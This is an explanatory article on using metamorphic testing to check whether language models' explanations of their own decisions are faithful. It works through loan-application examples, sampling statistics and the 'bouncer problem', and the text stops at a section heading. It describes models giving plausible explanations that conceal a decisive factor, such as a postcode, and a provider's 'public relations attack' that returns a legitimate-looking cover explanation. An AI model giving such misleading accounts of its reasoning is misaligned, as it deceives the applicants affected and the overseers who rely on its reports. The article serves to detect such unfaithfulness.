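# Metamorphic testing of what AI models say about themselves

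## Testing programs whose correct output is unknown

Metamorphic testing is a method for testing software when nobody knows the correct output. The tester runs the program on two or more related inputs and checks whether the outputs are related as a correct program's would be. Software engineers have used it since the late 1990s, first on numerical and graph programs, later on compilers, search engines, driving software and machine learning. It also suits statements that a language model makes about itself. When a model rejects a loan application and gives its reasons, the tester has no record of the true reasons to compare them with. But the tester can change the application, resubmit it and check whether the new decision fits the stated reasons.

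### The oracle problem

Every test needs a way to decide whether an output is right or wrong, which software engineers call a test oracle. For a program that sorts names, a tester can just look at the list. An oracle is much harder to find for a program that computes sines to 100 digits, because nobody knows sin(1.234) to 100 digits, and the obvious way to find out is to run another such program, which would also need testing. Sometimes an oracle exists but is impractical to use. To confirm that a route through a large network is the shortest, a tester could list every possible route, but the number of routes grows exponentially with the size of the network. Chen and Tse (2021), in *New Visions on Metamorphic Testing after a Quarter of a Century*, call a program non-testable in either situation. This difficulty is called the oracle problem.

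The tester of the sine program can still check it using the identity sin(π − x) = sin(x), which holds for every x. The sine of π − 1.234 must equal the sine of 1.234, so the tester can run the program on both inputs and compare the results without knowing the correct value.

A rule of this sort is called a metamorphic relation. If the inputs are related in one given way, the outputs must be related in another. Terragni (2026), in *From Untestable to Testable*, writes this as Rᵢ ⇒ Rₒ, an input relation that implies an output relation. For the sine program, x₂ = π − x₁ implies sin x₂ = sin x₁. The original test input, here x₁, is the source input, and the input the tester makes from it, here x₂, is the follow-up input. A violation is a test in which the inputs are related as required but the outputs are not.

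*Metamorphic Testing*, a 2018 review of the field by Chen, Kuo and colleagues, defines a metamorphic relation more broadly, as any necessary property of a function f that connects two or more inputs x₁, …, xₙ with their outputs f(x₁), …, f(xₙ). This definition includes relations in which a follow-up input depends on the source output. Suppose a program finds the shortest route from a to b, and the route runs through c. The shortest distances from a to c and from c to b must then add up to the shortest distance from a to b. The tester cannot choose c before seeing the first output. Many tests of a model's explanations have this form, since the tester has to read the explanation before deciding what to change.

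The definition excludes properties of a single input. A program that returns 1.3 for sin(x) is faulty, because −1 ≤ sin(x) ≤ 1, but this check involves only one input and so is not a metamorphic relation. The relation does not have to be an equality. *A Survey on Metamorphic Testing* (Segura, Fraser and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of a search engine, where adding a keyword to a query should never increase the number of results. Google returned about 4.2 million results for "metamorphic" and 8,380 for "metamorphic testing", which satisfies the relation, though nobody could say whether either count was correct.

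### One test, step by step

The sine function has a well-known series, sin(x) = x − x³/3! + x⁵/5! − …, which a program can add up term by term. Suppose that a programmer stops by mistake after the third term. A test then goes like this:

1. The tester picks a source input, 1.234, and runs the program. It returns 0.94466.
2. The tester makes the follow-up input from the relation: π − 1.234, or about 1.90759.
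3. The tester runs the program on the follow-up input. It returns 0.96116.
4. The tester compares the two outputs. They should be equal and they differ by 0.0165, far more than rounding could explain. This is a violation, and the program has a fault.

Even in this simple case, a tester working to 100 digits has to allow for rounding differences in the last digits. The tester also has to use more than 100 digits of π, or the follow-up input will be slightly off.

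The true value, to five places, is 0.94382, so both outputs in the example are wrong. Without the true value, the violation shows only that the program is wrong on at least one input, because the relation would hold if the program were correct on both. A Columbia University technical report, *Automatic System Testing of Programs without Test Oracles* (2009), likewise concludes that one output or the other is wrong, or both are. Finding out which outputs are wrong takes further work.

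### Why the relation must be a necessary property

The relation must follow logically from what the program is supposed to compute. Otherwise, a correct program can violate it, and the tester will report a fault that does not exist. For example, if every road runs both ways, swapping the start and the destination leaves the shortest distance unchanged. If some streets are one-way, the relation no longer holds in general. Even with two-way roads, the tester can compare only the distances because two different routes can tie for shortest, as Chen, Cheung and Yiu noted in *Metamorphic Testing* (1998), which introduced the method. Comparing the routes themselves would sometimes lead the tester to report a fault in a correct program.

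Metamorphic relations for language are rarely as certain to hold as those for the sine function. *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models* (Zheng, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) uses the example of a system that labels sentences positive, neutral or negative. Replacing "The movie is good" with "The movie is excellent" should not change the label. That is reasonable with three labels, but if the system gave one to five stars instead, it might well be correct to give the second sentence an extra star, and the same relation would produce false alarms.

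Passing a test is much weaker evidence of correctness than failing is of a fault. The faulty sine program above satisfies another valid relation, sin(−x) = −sin(x), on every input, because each of its three terms is an odd power of x. A program that returns 0 for every input satisfies both relations. So a program can pass a million tests and still be faulty, because it might violate the relation on an untested input, or it might satisfy the relation on every input but be wrong.

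Relations also differ in how easily a program can satisfy them by chance, a property Segura and colleagues call tightness. Two random 100-digit numbers almost never agree, but two random yes-or-no answers agree half the time, so passing a test that compares two yes-or-no answers is very weak evidence that the program is correct.

Testers can find more faults by using several relations that differ from one another. The 2018 review by Chen and colleagues cites a study of six programs in which an average of three to six diverse relations per program was enough to reveal at least 90% of the faults that an oracle could have detected. This result is encouraging, but Chen and colleagues also warn that most such experiments used small or medium-sized programs or covered only one field of application.

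### From numerical programs to language models

Elaine Weyuker described the problem in 1982, in *On Testing Non-Testable Programs*. Her examples included programs that people write because they do not know the answer. Engineers had partial remedies by the 1990s. Segura and colleagues recount that Manuel Blum and others checked numerical programs against identities such as P(x) = P(x₁) + P(x₂), and that specialists in fault tolerance ran a program on the same input expressed in different ways.

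Chen and colleagues generalised these ideas in their 1998 report, but they started from the question of what to do with tests that pass, which testers usually threw away. One of their examples is a program that looks for a number in the sorted list 4, 6, 10, 15, 18, 25, 40. It correctly returns position 6 for 25, but it has a bug that makes it drop one entry too many when it discards the lower half of the list. Chen and colleagues used the successful result to build two new tests, searches for the neighbours 18 and 40, and the program fails both.

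The method's best-known success came with compilers, the programs that translate source code into machine code. Le and colleagues took a C program, ran it on some input, deleted the statements that the run hadn't reached, and compiled both versions. The two versions must behave identically on that input. Testing this relation requires no knowledge of how a compiler works, and it exposed over 100 faults in GCC and LLVM, two of the most widely used compilers. The 2018 review by Chen and colleagues also reports new faults in three of the seven small programs of the Siemens suite, which testing researchers had been studying for two decades.

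Companies and government agencies have also used the method. Chen and Tse list Google's purchase of GraphicsFuzz, a company that tested mobile phone graphics drivers this way, along with uses at Facebook, Adobe, NASA and the US Environmental Protection Agency. The method suits machine learning because people train models largely because they cannot write down the correct output for every input. Zheng and colleagues reviewed 93 studies that combine metamorphic testing with language models, and Terragni's group ran about 560,000 such tests on three models with their tool LLMorph. The outputs tested in this work are mostly answers to tasks, such as sentiment labels, replies to questions and pieces of code.

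### When outputs vary from run to run

Unlike a sine program, a language model usually gives varying outputs for the same input, because it draws each token (a word or part of a word) from a probability distribution. Zheng and colleagues point out that the output can vary even when the model always takes the most probable next token, because of details of software and hardware.

Comparing one answer from each input is unreliable when a model's answers vary between runs. Suppose a model answers "yes" in 80% of runs on both the source input and the follow-up input, so the change to the input has had no effect. If the tester runs each input once, the two answers will differ with probability 2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.32, and about a third of the tests will report a false violation.

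Guderlei and Mayer proposed statistical metamorphic testing for programs with random output. In this method, the relation holds between distributions of outputs. Yoo, in *Metamorphic Testing of Stochastic Optimisation*, describes the procedure for programs that search for good solutions partly at random. The tester runs the program N times each on the source input and the follow-up input, then applies a statistical test to the two samples. If they differ by more than chance would easily explain, the program is probably faulty. Yoo tried this on a program that chooses which features to include in the next version of a software product. The order in which the candidate features appear should not affect how good the chosen set is, so Yoo compared the scores of the solutions under two orderings. The method detected certain classes of deliberately planted faults. *Testing convolutional neural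 network based deep learning systems*, a study of neural networks that start training from random weights, uses the same approach so that testers need not fix the random seed.

The verdict can now be wrong by chance. A tester who accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm will fail about one correct program in twenty, and a small sample may miss a small effect. The tester also has to choose what to compare. Yoo's outline compares averages, but a program that always returns 5 has the same average as one that returns 0 or 10 with equal probability. Comparing averages is enough for yes-or-no answers, because the share of "yes" describes the whole distribution. Free-text explanations are harder to compare, because someone must first decide which differently worded explanations count as the same.

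### Statements that a model makes about itself

A self-description is any statement by a model about its own reasons, dispositions or actions. The most familiar kind gives reasons for a single answer. For example, a model might decline a loan application and explain that the applicant's debts are too high for their income. Debts and income are stated factors, features of the input that the explanation cites. The applicant's postcode is an unstated factor if it appears in the application but not in the explanation. Many models also write a chain of thought, which is reasoning that comes before the final answer and, unlike an explanation written afterwards, can help produce it.

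A model can also make claims that go beyond the current case. When it says "I would approve this application if the income were 10,000 higher", it predicts its decision on one specific input, which a tester can submit. The claim "I do not take nationality into account" describes a disposition that applies to every application the model might receive. No number of tests could confirm this claim, but a clear effect of nationality on the decisions would contradict it.

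Reports of actions come mainly from agents, which are models that use tools such as a code editor or a web browser. An agent might write that it ran a program's test suite and every test passed. If a complete log of the agent's commands is available, it can serve as an oracle, because anyone who has it can look up what happened. Without the log, the report is as hard to check as an explanation.

A self-description is faithful if it matches what produced the behaviour, and plausible if people find it convincing. It can easily be one without the other. Lenders do turn people down for excessive debt, so the explanation above is plausible, but it is unfaithful if the postcode determined the decision. A model might also write that it declined the application because it had declined the previous three in the same conversation. A loan officer would find that absurd, but it might be faithful. People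 who rate explanations are therefore measuring plausibility, unless they have independent evidence about the cause.

Faithfulness is also separate from correctness, since a model can make a sound decision and misdescribe its reasons. An unfaithful explanation is not necessarily a lie, because the model may have no accurate information about its own workings.

An oracle for faithfulness would have to determine how the model's billions of parameters produced the answer. Someone testing an explanation therefore has the same problem as someone testing the sine program, but without an equivalent of trigonometry from which to derive the relations.

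### What an API returns

Most outsiders reach commercial models through an API, an interface that lets their software send inputs and read outputs but doesn't show them the model's weights or internal activity. This black-box access is enough for metamorphic testing, which only compares outputs.

However, the reply may leave out the chain of thought. Anthropic states in its developer documentation that the reasoning text its API returns is always a summary of the raw chain of thought, and that many models return no reasoning text by default. OpenAI also withholds the raw reasoning and offers summaries for some models. It can also supply the reasoning in encrypted form, which the caller cannot read but can send back in later turns. Models with downloadable weights are more open. One participant on OpenAI's developer forum noted that OpenAI's gpt-oss gives full access to its reasoning text.

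Anyone auditing a closed model's reasoning is therefore usually auditing a summary of it. If the summary does not mention the postcode, the reasoning may have ignored the postcode, or the summary may have left it out. A violation is then evidence that the text users see is unfaithful, but it does not show whether the chain of thought was.

Other restrictions affect which follow-up inputs a tester can build. OpenAI lets callers set how much effort a model puts into reasoning, with levels that vary by model, and a tester has to keep that setting the same for source and follow-up. According to Anthropic's migration guide, callers cannot turn off reasoning on Claude Fable 5.1, so nobody outside the company can compare the model's answers with and without it. The documentation of LiteLLM, a tool for calling many companies' models, adds that Fable 5.1 rejects any change to the temperature, which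 controls how random the output is, so a tester cannot reduce the randomness and has to rely on repeated runs. The model also rejects prefill, in which the caller writes the opening of the reply, so a tester cannot insert altered reasoning there to see whether the final answer changes.

Long conversations are harder to test because, for certain accounts and models, Anthropic's API returns an error if the caller edits anything before an encrypted block of reasoning. Dropping the block avoids the error but removes the model's earlier reasoning from the conversation. A tester who changes a detail in an early message this way therefore changes two things at once, so a fair comparison requires dropping the same blocks from the source conversation.

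## How a self-description becomes a testable relation

The tester of a self-description has no equivalent of trigonometry, so the relation has to come from the self-description itself. If a model writes that it declined a loan because of the applicant's debts, and this is true, then changing the debts should change its decisions. An outcome that contradicts the statement is evidence against it, provided the tester has read the statement correctly. Most researchers who have built such tests do not call them metamorphic, but the tests have the same structure.

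### Building the test

In an invented example, a model assesses an application for a loan of 15,000. The applicant earns 42,000 a year, has worked for the same employer for six years and pays 1,575 a month on existing debts, which is 45% of income. The form also includes a postcode. The model declines the application and explains that the debt payments are too high for the income, and that the steady job, though a strength, does not make up for them.

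The tester first collects the decision and the explanation many times, because both vary. Suppose in 50 runs the model approves the loan 4 times, and its explanations nearly always cite the debts and never the postcode. *Walk the Talk?* (Matton et al., 2025) similarly measures how often a model's explanations present each factor as an influence on the answer.

Next, the tester works out what the explanation implies about other applications. *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (Chen, Zhong and colleagues, 2023) treats this as a logical entailment task. Annotators read a question, the model's answer and its explanation, then decide whether these imply how the model should answer a new question. If a model explains that omnivores can use chopsticks, it should answer "yes" when asked whether pigs can, because pigs are omnivores. If it explains only that omnivores can eat meat, the explanation doesn't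 imply an answer about pigs and chopsticks. The annotators fill gaps with common knowledge, which the model may lack, so a model that classifies pigs as herbivores could answer "no" without contradicting itself.

Readers often disagree about what a model's explanation implies about its other answers. One model explained that a monkey would not outlive a human because monkeys live about 20 years and humans about 80. Some annotators thought they could predict from this how the model would answer "Can turtles outlive sharks?", since it evidently compares lifespans. Others thought they couldn't, since the explanation gives no lifespan for turtles or sharks. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, the annotators' agreement was 0.50 for general-knowledge questions and 0.27 when the model's task was to pick the better of two replies to a post. GPT-4 agreed with the annotators about as well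 as they agreed with one another, so a tester can automate this judgment, though doing so doesn't remove the ambiguity.

A tester must decide how to interpret a factor's absence from an explanation. Matton and colleagues take it to imply that the factor had no influence. This is fair for a factor with a large effect, but a two-sentence explanation cannot list every factor with a slight one. An explicit dismissal is easier to test. In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) found that Grok 4.1 Fast sometimes described a loan applicant's demographics as "noted but irrelevant to financial underwriting". Their method counts this as a mention and sets the case aside, because they were looking for factors that explanations do not cite. A metamorphic tester, however, can treat it as a clear claim that changing the demographics will not change the decision.

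The tester then writes the follow-up applications, changing the feature and leaving everything else alone, except for values that depend on it. If the form lists both income and the share of it that goes on debts, a tester who changes the income must also recalculate the share. Matton and colleagues make some follow-ups by replacing a value and others by removing the information. The two methods can give different results. For example, a lender may not care which postcode an applicant has but still be suspicious of a form without one.

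Either the tested model or a second language model can write the follow-up inputs. *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?* (Madsen, Chandar and Reddy, 2024) gives an example in which Llama 2 rejects a candidate for a software job. When the tester asks for a minimal edit to the résumé that would change the answer to "yes", the model replaces a biology degree with one in computer science. The edited résumé is then the follow-up input. Errors in the edits are a common cause of false alarms, whoever writes them.

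Each follow-up goes to the model in a new session. Madsen and colleagues explain that a model might otherwise give the opposite answer only because the conversation contains a request for it. Earlier decisions can also influence a self-description. *Self-Interpretability* (Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues, 2025) studied how well models report the weight they give to each attribute of a product. It never had a model make choices and report weights in the same session, where the model could have inferred the weights from its choices. To explain a particular decision, however, a model needs to see that decision.

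The rest of the prompt has to stay the same, including any request for reasons, because writing out reasons can change the decision. Arcuschin and colleagues found biases of 3 to 5 percentage points in hiring decisions, while an earlier study of the same résumés found 6 to 12. They note that the smaller biases fit the earlier study's finding that a chain of thought reduces the bias.

Finally, the tester compares how often the model gives each answer. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) samples 30 responses to each version of a prompt. It counts an edit as changing the behaviour if the rate moves by at least 50 percentage points, and as not changing it if the rate moves by at most 15. Edits in between get neither label. In one case, Gemma 3 misstated the range of a random-number function in 26 of 30 responses. The proposed explanation was that the parameter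 names "max" and "min" had misled it. When the researchers' software renamed them "a" and "b", the error appeared in 1 of 30.

A gap between the two thresholds makes sense with samples of this size. If the true rate is near one half, the difference in rates between two sets of 30 responses has a standard error of about 13 percentage points, so a shift of 15 points could easily be chance.

### Four families of relation

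The relations that a tester can build in this way fall into four families.

| Family | Change to the input | Expected output | What a violation suggests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unstated factor | Change a feature that the explanation omits or dismisses | The same decision, about as often | The feature influenced the decision and the explanation concealed this |
| Decisive factor | Change a feature that the explanation presents as decisive, by enough to remove the stated reason | A different decision | The stated reason did not drive the decision, or some other reason was sufficient without it |
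| Forecast | Submit the case about which the model made a prediction | The predicted decision | The model predicts its own behaviour wrongly |
| Rewording | Ask the same question about the model in other words | A reply with the same meaning | At least one reply is wrong, and the wording affects which reply the model gives |

In *Systematicity, Compositionality and Transitivity of Deep NLP Models*, Manino, Rozanova and colleagues (2022) found three forms of expected output in earlier metamorphic tests of language software: the outputs must be equivalent, they must be similar enough to pass a threshold, or a score must change in a given direction. Decisions can be compared for equivalence, but free-text replies usually need a similarity threshold, which the tester has to choose.

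Here is how the invented application might fare in each family, with 50 runs per version and invented results throughout.

To test an unstated factor, the tester replaces the postcode with one from a wealthier district. Approvals rise from 4 to 19, a difference that would arise by chance less than once in a thousand such comparisons. This is a violation because the postcode affected the decision but the explanations never cited it.

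*Decisive factor.* The tester restores the postcode and cuts the debt payments from 1,575 to 700 a month, which is 20% of income. The model now approves 41 times. The relation holds, so the debts mattered much as the model had stated, although its explanation was incomplete.

When the tester asks the model what would have changed its decision, it writes a forecast that it would approve the application if the income were 10,000 higher. The tester then submits the application with an income of 52,000, which lowers the debt payments to 36% of income. The model approves it 12 times. The forecast is wrong even if "I would approve" means only that approval is more likely than not.

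*Rewording.* The tester shows the model its original decision and asks whether it would approve the application at an income of 52,000. The model answers "yes" in 44 runs. The tester then asks, in new sessions, whether it would still decline at 52,000. If the model's answers were consistent, it would answer "no" about 44 times, but it does so 29 times, so its forecast depends partly on how the tester phrases the question.

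The rewording relation is the only one of the four that compares statements with each other without checking a decision, so a model that gives the same false account under every wording will pass. The tester also has to check that the two questions are equivalent. Madsen and colleagues, for example, vary their prompts by asking how "you" or how "a human" would classify a text. This is a useful check on a sentiment label, but a model asked about its own reasons could truthfully give different answers to the two versions.

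Small changes in wording do affect self-descriptions. In *Measuring What LLMs Think They Do*, AlMarri, Ravaut and colleagues (2025) asked four small models whether each feature of a loan record had a positive, negative or neutral effect on their predictions. They compared the replies with SHAP, a method that estimates how much each feature contributes to a prediction. Mistral 7B agreed with SHAP on 3 of 12 loan features. When the prompt also requested a brief explanation, it agreed on 7, so at least four of its replies changed. On a bankruptcy dataset, the same addition lowered its agreement from 7 of 20 features to 4. AlMarri and colleagues were measuring accuracy and did not present this as a metamorphic test, but comparing the results from the two prompts applies the rewording relation.

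### Explanations that imply too little

Suppose the model had explained its decision by writing "I weighed all factors". This suggests that income, debts and postcode all had some influence, but not how much or in which direction. The tester has no relation to check, because the explanation fits both a large postcode effect and one too small to measure.

Chen, Zhong and colleagues call a new input unsimulatable when the explanation does not settle what the model should answer. Such inputs were common even when they asked language models to write questions that an explanation was likely to settle. Their best combination of models succeeded for 59% of general-knowledge questions and 79% of comparisons between replies. They scored explanations only on the settled questions, so a model could score well by being vague unless it is sure to be right. To guard against this, they also report how varied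 the settled questions are.

Training can even make a model's self-descriptions vaguer. In *Self-CTRL*, Pres, Ruis and colleagues (2026) trained models to make their stated rules agree with their behaviour. The models often drifted towards the rule "be safe" for every situation, which is consistent with nearly anything a model does. Pres and colleagues countered this partly by prompting the model to state what it will not write, what it will write and under which conditions. They also warn that the test requests must fall on both sides of a rule. If the model complies with every request in the sample, a vague rule about refusals scores as well as a precise one.

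A loan tester can do the same by asking what level of debt would change the decision, then submitting applications just above and below that level. This tests the answer to the narrower question, but the original explanation remains uninformative.

"Income mattered" is more specific than "I weighed all factors", but it doesn't imply that every change in income would change the decision. Suppose the model declines every application in which debt payments exceed 40% of income and approves the rest. The applicant pays 18,900 a year on debt, so approval requires an income of at least 18,900 / 0.40 = 47,250. Raising the income from 42,000 to 47,000 has no effect, and neither does any cut. A tester who tried only those changes and expected a different answer would report a false violation, even though income matters a great deal under this rule.

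The statement "income mattered" implies that some change in income would affect the decision. A few failed attempts cannot refute this, because the tester may not have tried the right change. If the model adds that a higher income helps, the tester can check that raising the income never makes approval less likely. The strongest relation comes from a statement that income was decisive and that a particular amount would have been enough.

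Real effects can also be too small to change most answers. When Arcuschin and colleagues varied a sentence about religious affiliation in 2,500 loan applications, Claude Sonnet 4 approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often, a net difference of about 90 decisions. A tester who tried the change on a single application would probably have seen no difference.

### A precedent with numerical explanations

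*Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set* (Spieker, Betten and Gotlieb, 2026) is the closest work that explicitly uses metamorphic testing. It tests explanations of conventional machine learning models that predict a number from a table of features. Some of the models predict California house prices from 8 features, and the others predict red wine quality ratings from 11. A Rashomon set is a group of models that predict about equally well but may do so in different ways. Spieker and colleagues trained 85 models on each dataset and kept those whose error was within 15% of the best, which left 16 for housing and 27 for wine.

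The explanations came from SHAP and from LIME, which fits a simple model to the original model's behaviour around a particular input. Both score every feature's importance to the prediction. Spieker and colleagues then shifted features by a fixed amount and compared the effect on the predictions with the scores. The table shows how often each of their five relations failed. For relations that compare two models, the rates cover only the pairs to which the relation applies.

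| Relation | Housing, SHAP | Housing, LIME | Wine, SHAP | Wine, LIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shifting the top-scoring feature moves the prediction more than shifting the lowest-scoring one | 6% | 6% | 26% | 20% |
| If two models share a top feature, shifting it moves both predictions in the same direction | 1% | 2% | 14% | 14% |
| If two models have different top features, each is more sensitive to its own than the other model is | 76% | 72% | 66% | too few pairs |
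| Shifting a feature with a score near zero changes neither the prediction nor the explanation much | 33% | 30% | 28% | 26% |
| For the top two features, the effects on the prediction are in the same ratio as the scores | 51% | 33% | 70% | 69% |

The scores were informative. Across all features, the rank correlation between score and effect was 0.63 for SHAP and 0.71 for LIME on housing, and about 0.3 for both on wine, compared with roughly zero for random scores. The methods usually identified the most important feature but were poor at measuring how much more important it was than the next. About three in ten features with scores near zero still had a noticeable effect, so a low score was weak evidence that a model did not use a feature.

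The comparisons between models are harder to interpret. When SHAP gave two models different top features, their behaviour usually did not differ in the way the scores suggested. Spieker and colleagues suspect that many such differences come from the explanation method rather than the models. LIME gave all 27 wine models the same top feature on nearly every input. One feature may dominate, or LIME may hide differences between the models, and the experiment cannot show which. The experiment also used only 50 test inputs per dataset.

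Some of these failures may be false alarms, because not all five relations are necessary properties of a correct explanation. For example, a model might compute 2a + b, where a and b are independent features that both average zero. SHAP scores a feature by its contribution relative to the average, so for an input with a = 0.1 and b = 1, the scores are 0.2 for a and 1 for b. But adding 1 to a changes the prediction by 2, twice as much as adding 1 to b. The first relation fails even though both scores are correct. Spieker and colleagues treat a violation as a reason to investigate, not as proof that the explanation method has failed.

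### When the model writes the explanation

Some of these relations carry over to free text. A feature with a score near zero is like a factor that the text doesn't mention, and a top-scoring feature is like a factor described as decisive. The forecast and rewording relations have no counterpart for scores, because a list of scores contains no answers to questions and no predictions about specific cases, such as "I would approve at an income of 52,000".

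However, text seldom gives amounts, so the tester cannot check whether effects are in proportion. Even a ranking is hard to test. If a model writes that debts mattered more than job history, the tester must decide how many years of employment count as the same size of change as 500 a month in debt. Spieker and colleagues first put all their features on a common scale, but a paragraph of reasons has no such scale. The tester can instead ask the model for numbers. Plunkett and colleagues trained GPT-4o to make choices using random weights for each attribute, then asked it to report the weights. The reported weights correlated at 0.54 with those it actually used.

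Free text can also refer to ideas that don't match the fields of a form. "Financial stability" might cover income, savings and years in the job, so the tester has to decide which of them to change. Even when an explanation is clearly worded, a reader may not draw the right conclusions from it. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, gave GPT-5-mini explanations of how smaller models had answered one question, then had it predict those models' answers to another. Sentences with fixed wording that named the most influential passage improved its exact-match accuracy by 10 to 17 percentage points. When GPT-4o-mini turned such evidence into fluent prose, the improvement was only about 2 points.

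The most important difference is where the explanation comes from. SHAP calculates its scores by running the model on many altered inputs, so the scores necessarily depend on the model's behaviour. For a loan form with 21 features, AlMarri and colleagues needed about 440 runs per application. A model can write its own explanation in one run on the unaltered input. This doesn't guarantee that the explanation is connected to the decision, so the follow-up runs may be the first evidence that it is.

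In *Detecting Incorrect LLM Explanations for Automated Program Repair*, Nguyen Tung, Tian and colleagues (2026) apply explicit metamorphic relations to free text from language models, but their purpose is different: to test whether a model has correctly explained a software bug. They rewrite the faulty program in ways that keep the bug or change it, ask the model how to fix each version, and then ask it whether each fix applies to the original. The model should accept the fixes for versions that keep the bug and reject the rest. When the method flagged an explanation as incorrect, it was right 92% of the time on average, and it caught 64% of the incorrect ones.

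These explanations are about the program, not the model, so the method does not test faithfulness. Nguyen Tung and colleagues also show the model its original fix while it explains the new versions, because they want to see whether it can defend that fix consistently. A test of faithfulness needs separate sessions so that the model's original answer does not influence its later ones. They also check their follow-up inputs in a way a loan tester cannot, by running each rewritten program and discarding any supposedly equivalent version that does not fail the same tests as the original.

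## What one query and many queries can reveal

Most people who receive an explanation cannot send follow-up inputs. A loan applicant gets one decision and one set of reasons, and cannot keep resubmitting the form with different postcodes. In a 2019 preprint and a 2020 article in *Nature Machine Intelligence*, computer scientists Erwan Le Merrer and Gilles Trédan studied what someone can find out from one query and how much more they can find out from many. They compared the automated system to a nightclub bouncer who turns people away because of their skin colour. Admitting this would expose an offence, so the bouncer gives a reason that the guest is likely to accept, such as white shoes. The bouncer problem is the task of detecting such false reasons from the decisions and explanations alone.

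### Legitimate and forbidden features

Le Merrer and Trédan split every input x into legitimate features, x_l, and forbidden features, x_d. A feature counts as forbidden if the provider does not want to admit using it, whether because the law prohibits it or because it is a trade secret. A classifier C gives each input one of two decisions. It is legitimate if changing the forbidden features never changes the decision:

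C(x_l, x_d) = C(x_l, x_d′) for all x_l, x_d and x_d′.

The user reaches the classifier through an API and gets back a decision, y, with an explanation. The explanation has to be true of the user's own input, so a bouncer cannot cite white shoes as the reason for refusing someone in black ones. It also has to fit the decision, which Le Merrer and Trédan take to mean that whenever the reason holds, the decision follows. A guest refused for wearing white shoes can confirm the shoes and the refusal, but cannot tell from one visit whether the club refuses everyone in white shoes. These rules are deliberately strict, because a provider who can deceive users under them can do so more easily with vague or incomplete explanations.

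### Why a single explanation is not enough

Suppose the real classifier uses a forbidden feature. The provider can hide this in three steps, which Le Merrer and Trédan call a public relations attack:

1. Run the real classifier on the input x and get the decision y.
2. Find a second classifier, C′, that uses only legitimate features and also gives y for this input.
3. Return y with an explanation of C′.

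Step 2 is always possible because C′ has to agree with the real classifier on only one input. A classifier that returns y for everybody would work, and so would half of all legitimate classifiers. The legitimate classifiers can be paired off so that each reverses every decision of the other, and exactly one in each pair returns y for this input.

An honest provider who really used C′ would have sent the same decision and explanation, so the user cannot tell from this reply which provider sent it.

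A provider can give a less suspicious explanation than "we refuse everybody". For example, a club might refuse disguised guests who are 60 or older and admit disguised guests who are younger. When a disguised guest of 62 arrives, the provider deletes the age test from the rule and keeps the branch that this guest followed. The shortened rule refuses anyone in disguise, so the explanation is "we do not let in disguised people". For a disguised guest of 49, the same procedure produces "we allow disguised people", which also leaves out age.

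The proof does not depend on intent, so it also applies to a language model that gives an unfaithful explanation by accident. If the model's letter cites an applicant's debts, a lender that considered only debts could have sent the same letter.

### Incoherent pairs

The two guests wore the same disguise but got different decisions, so they could expose the club by comparing their experiences. Le Merrer and Trédan call two inputs with the same legitimate features but different decisions an incoherent pair.

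An incoherent pair exists exactly when the classifier uses forbidden features. If it ignores them, two inputs with the same legitimate features must get the same decision, so there is no incoherent pair. Conversely, if there is no incoherent pair, we can set the forbidden features of any input to some fixed value, say age 40, without changing the decision, so the decision depends only on the legitimate features.

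This is a metamorphic relation, although Le Merrer and Trédan do not use the term. The follow-up input keeps the legitimate features of the source input and changes the forbidden ones, and the two decisions must match. An incoherent pair violates the relation. The relation belongs to the unstated-factor family, except that the tester takes the list of features to change from the law or a policy rather than from the explanation.

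An incoherent pair alone proves only that the decisions depend on forbidden features, although Le Merrer and Trédan treat it as proof of the attack. A club that openly announced its age rule would produce the same pairs. The tester also needs the explanation, to show that the provider presented the decision as if age played no part.

A tester who tries every possible input is certain to find an incoherent pair if there is one, but this is rarely practical. A form with only 24 yes-or-no questions has 2²⁴ possible sets of answers, or nearly 17 million.

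### How many pairs a tester needs

To see how common incoherent pairs are, Le Merrer and Trédan trained 30 small neural networks on the German Credit dataset, which describes 1,000 bank customers by 24 features and labels each a good or bad risk. The networks were right about 77% of the time on average. For each network, they set aside 50 customers and replaced each one's forbidden features with those of each of the other 49 in turn, giving 50 × 49 = 2,450 altered profiles. They counted how often the predicted risk changed. The experiment used the networks' decisions without any explanations.

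Few of the predictions changed: between 0.27% and 2.27% when they swapped one feature, and 4.25% when they swapped all four.

These rates determine how many pairs a tester needs. If a fraction p of pairs are incoherent, one random pair misses the problem with probability 1 − p, and n independent pairs all miss it with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. For 99% confidence this must be at most 0.01, so

n ≥ ln(0.01) / ln(1 − p).

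With p = 0.0425, this gives 4.605 / 0.0434 ≈ 106.04, which rounds up to 107 pairs. The preprint and the journal article both give 160, and their other counts are also too high for 99% confidence.

| Feature changed | Predictions that changed | Pairs for 99% | Pairs for 99.9% | Pairs as printed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employment | 1.86% | 246 | 368 | 490 |
| Sex and marital status | 0.27% | 1,704 | 2,555 | 2,555 |
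| Age | 1.40% | 327 | 490 | 368 |
| Foreign status | 2.27% | 201 | 301 | 301 |
| All four | 4.25% | 107 | 160 | 160 |

The printed counts match the formula at 99.9% confidence if the figures for employment and age are swapped. Le Merrer and Trédan seem to have used 0.001 where they meant 0.01 and listed these two features in the wrong order. The difference does not affect their conclusion that an isolated user would struggle to detect the attack.

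A model with an incoherence rate of 4.25% would produce no incoherent pair among 107 about 1% of the time. A tester who gets this result can't conclude that the model is fair with 99% probability, because the tester doesn't know the model's real rate. Across the 30 networks, the rate had a standard deviation of 3.13 percentage points when all four features changed. A network one standard deviation below the average would have a rate of 1.12%, and the tester would need 409 pairs to have the same 99% chance of detecting it. The formula also assumes that the pairs are independent, but 49 altered copies of one customer are hardly independent.

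More extreme changes produce more incoherent pairs. When the researchers gave one forbidden feature a random value, such as any age from 18 to 100, 8.09% of predictions changed, which would reduce the number of pairs needed to 55. But some of the resulting customers were unrealistic, and a provider might recognise them as tests.

Stronger discrimination is also easier to find. Suppose a lender approves 50% of men and 40% of otherwise identical women, and every woman it approves would also be approved if she were a man. Then 10% of matched pairs are incoherent, and 44 pairs are enough. Matched pairs can also reveal discrimination that doesn't show up in approval rates. For example, a lender might approve half of each group even though changing an applicant's sex would reverse many decisions, some in favor of men and others in favor of women. Many pairs would then be incoherent.

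### When explanations help the search

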